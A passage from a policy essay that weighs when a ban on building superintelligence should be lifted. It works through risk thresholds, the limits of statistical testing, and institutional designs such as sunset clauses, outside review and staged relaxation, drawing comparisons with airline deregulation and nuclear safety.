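| Lifting an AI ban | 1,000 | 10,000,000 | 0.01 per cent |

With these numbers, reformers could have been very unsure about airline deregulation and still have been right to try it. Lifting the AI ban would bring ten times the benefit of airline deregulation, but the possible loss is 50,000 times as large, so the highest acceptable probability of that loss is 5,000 times smaller.

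The answer depends on the benefit as much as on the danger. Someone who expected advanced AI to end most disease and poverty might put the benefit at 1,000,000, which would raise the threshold to 10 per cent. Scher and colleagues write that many experts put the chance of human extinction from AI at around that level. Two officials who agreed about the danger could therefore still disagree about whether to lift the ban.

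The formula also includes the extra risk from lifting the ban. A leaky ban leaves some danger, because a government or company might build superintelligence in secret. Suppose the chance of disaster is 3 per cent with the ban and 3.005 per cent without it. The extra risk is only 0.005 percentage points, so lifting the ban passes the test in the table even though the total risk is alarming. Scher and colleagues accept that world leaders might one day have to weigh the danger of a secret project against the danger of abandoning the agreement.

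Officials would also have to choose when to end the ban. Suppose each year of delay loses 50 of the 1,000 units of benefit. Waiting another year is worthwhile if the research done in that time would cut the chance of disaster by more than 50 ÷ 10,000,000, or 0.0005 percentage points. The ban might therefore be worth keeping for a while even after the risk had fallen below the threshold of 0.01 per cent. Once research stopped reducing a risk that was already below the threshold, further delay would only lose benefits. If progress stopped while the risk was still above it, the ban would, on these numbers, be worth keeping indefinitely.

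Nobody could measure such a small risk just by running tests. By a statistical rule of thumb, *n* independent trials with no failures give about 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below 3 ÷ *n*. Supporting a figure of 0.01 per cent would therefore take 30,000 trials without a failure. Nobody could safely run that many trials of superintelligence, because a single failure might be an irreversible catastrophe.

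A few writers have still proposed numerical limits. *Proposing the Conditional AI Safety Treaty* suggests allowing a general AI system if its developer can show a regulator that the risk of losing control is below, say, 0.002 per cent a year. It describes this as the level of safety accepted for nuclear reactors. *New AI safety treaty paper out* cites an American goal of less than 1 in 10,000 a year for damage to a reactor's core, or 0.01 per cent, which is five times as high.

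Nuclear engineers can estimate the chance of a rare accident by combining the failure rates of pumps, valves and other parts. AI researchers have no comparable figures for the parts of a model, whose inner workings Scher and colleagues call "effectively opaque". An agency head's estimate would therefore depend heavily on judgement. The calculation would still be useful for showing whether critics disagreed about the chance of disaster, the size of the loss or the benefits of going ahead.

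### Lasting too long or closing too early

A body enforcing an AI ban could easily continue after the reason for it has gone. No set number of experts makes a "broad scientific consensus", so a few prominent doubters could hold up a decision for years. The agency's staff would produce much of the evidence and could always find another question to study. Meanwhile, patients might die of diseases that better AI could have helped to cure, a harm as irreversible as any disaster. Casar himself told Roll Call and other reporters that he was excited about AI's potential for "medical breakthroughs".

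The body's own powers could also become dangerous. Inspectors would monitor computer chips and track researchers. Scher and colleagues concede that a government could misuse this system for authoritarian ends, although they think a race to superintelligence carries a greater risk of the same kind. If the original danger passed, people would still be under surveillance but get no protection in return.

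The body could also close too early, partly because it had worked. After several quiet years, voters might conclude that the danger had never been real, even though the ban had prevented it. *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, by thezvi, reports that in the organisers' polling, 64 per cent of people agreed with the 2025 Statement and 5 per cent supported the status quo. Support for the Statement could fade without any change in the technology. A president who disliked the ban could also dismiss most of the staff and leave the ban unenforced.

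Closing the body too early would be hard to reverse. Once a company had released a dangerous model, people could copy it, and a new ban on training would not remove the copies. Scher and colleagues point out that governments would then have to control the use of AI as well as its training, which would require much more intrusive rules. Incomplete records could make closing too early more likely by making AI look safer than it was, as unreported harms in trials did for gene therapy.

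A rule that makes the ban harder to lift protects more against closing the agency too early, but it also makes the agency more likely to last too long. Better evidence is the main way to reduce both risks at once.

### Rules that could help the body close at the right time

Under a sunset clause, the agency would close on a fixed date unless legislators renewed it, so delay would no longer favour the agency. But Congress chose the Board's closing date after seeing airlines operate without the Board's controls. The date for an AI ban might arrive before anyone knew how to build superintelligence safely, and companies could prepare to start training the next day. Legislators could instead require a vote on a fixed date and keep the ban if they failed to reach a decision. That would better protect against closing the agency too early, but the agency could again survive because legislators failed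 to act.

**Outside review.** An independent panel could publish its own estimates of the danger from AI and the harm done by the ban. The National Institutes of Health used an outside study this way before ending most special reviews of gene therapy. Sanders and Casar would create a board of experts to advise their new department, but the board might not be neutral. Many people who understand advanced AI have worked for the companies a ban would restrict, and others have campaigned for a ban. Adding economists and nuclear safety experts would bring in people with less at stake, but they would need AI specialists to provide much of the technical evidence.

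The body could relax the ban in stages, raising its limits a little at a time and tightening them again if tests went badly. Its leaders might find it easier to recommend one small step than complete repeal. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes a proposal for a "verified slowdown" in which companies in several countries would approach superintelligence over perhaps a decade.

However, the steps could be larger than they looked. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the calculations needed to reach a given level of ability fall by two-thirds each year as methods improve. If the body doubled its training limit every year and methods kept improving at that pace, the effective limit would rise sixfold in one year and 36-fold in two. A single invention could also make a cautious step much larger. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, reduced the calculations needed by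 a factor of about seven.

Congress had moved aviation safety out of the Board long before it closed, so aircraft inspections continued after route and fare controls ended. A government could similarly have a permanent agency test models, track chips and investigate accidents while a temporary one enforced the ban. The temporary agency's leaders could then recommend closing it without leaving the industry unsupervised. The duties would be harder to separate than they were for airlines, because a ban on dangerous AI is itself a safety rule. The two agencies might disagree about whether a system was dangerous, and a company could take its case to whichever agency was more likely to side with it.

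A promise like the one Carter made to the Board's employees would give an AI-ban body's staff less reason to exaggerate the danger to protect their jobs. It would not change the minds of staff who joined because they feared AI. Nor would it remove the temptation for officials to help lift the ban in the hope of a much higher salary at an AI company. The law could bar former officials from working for AI companies for several years, but that would deter some of the experts the body most needed to hire.
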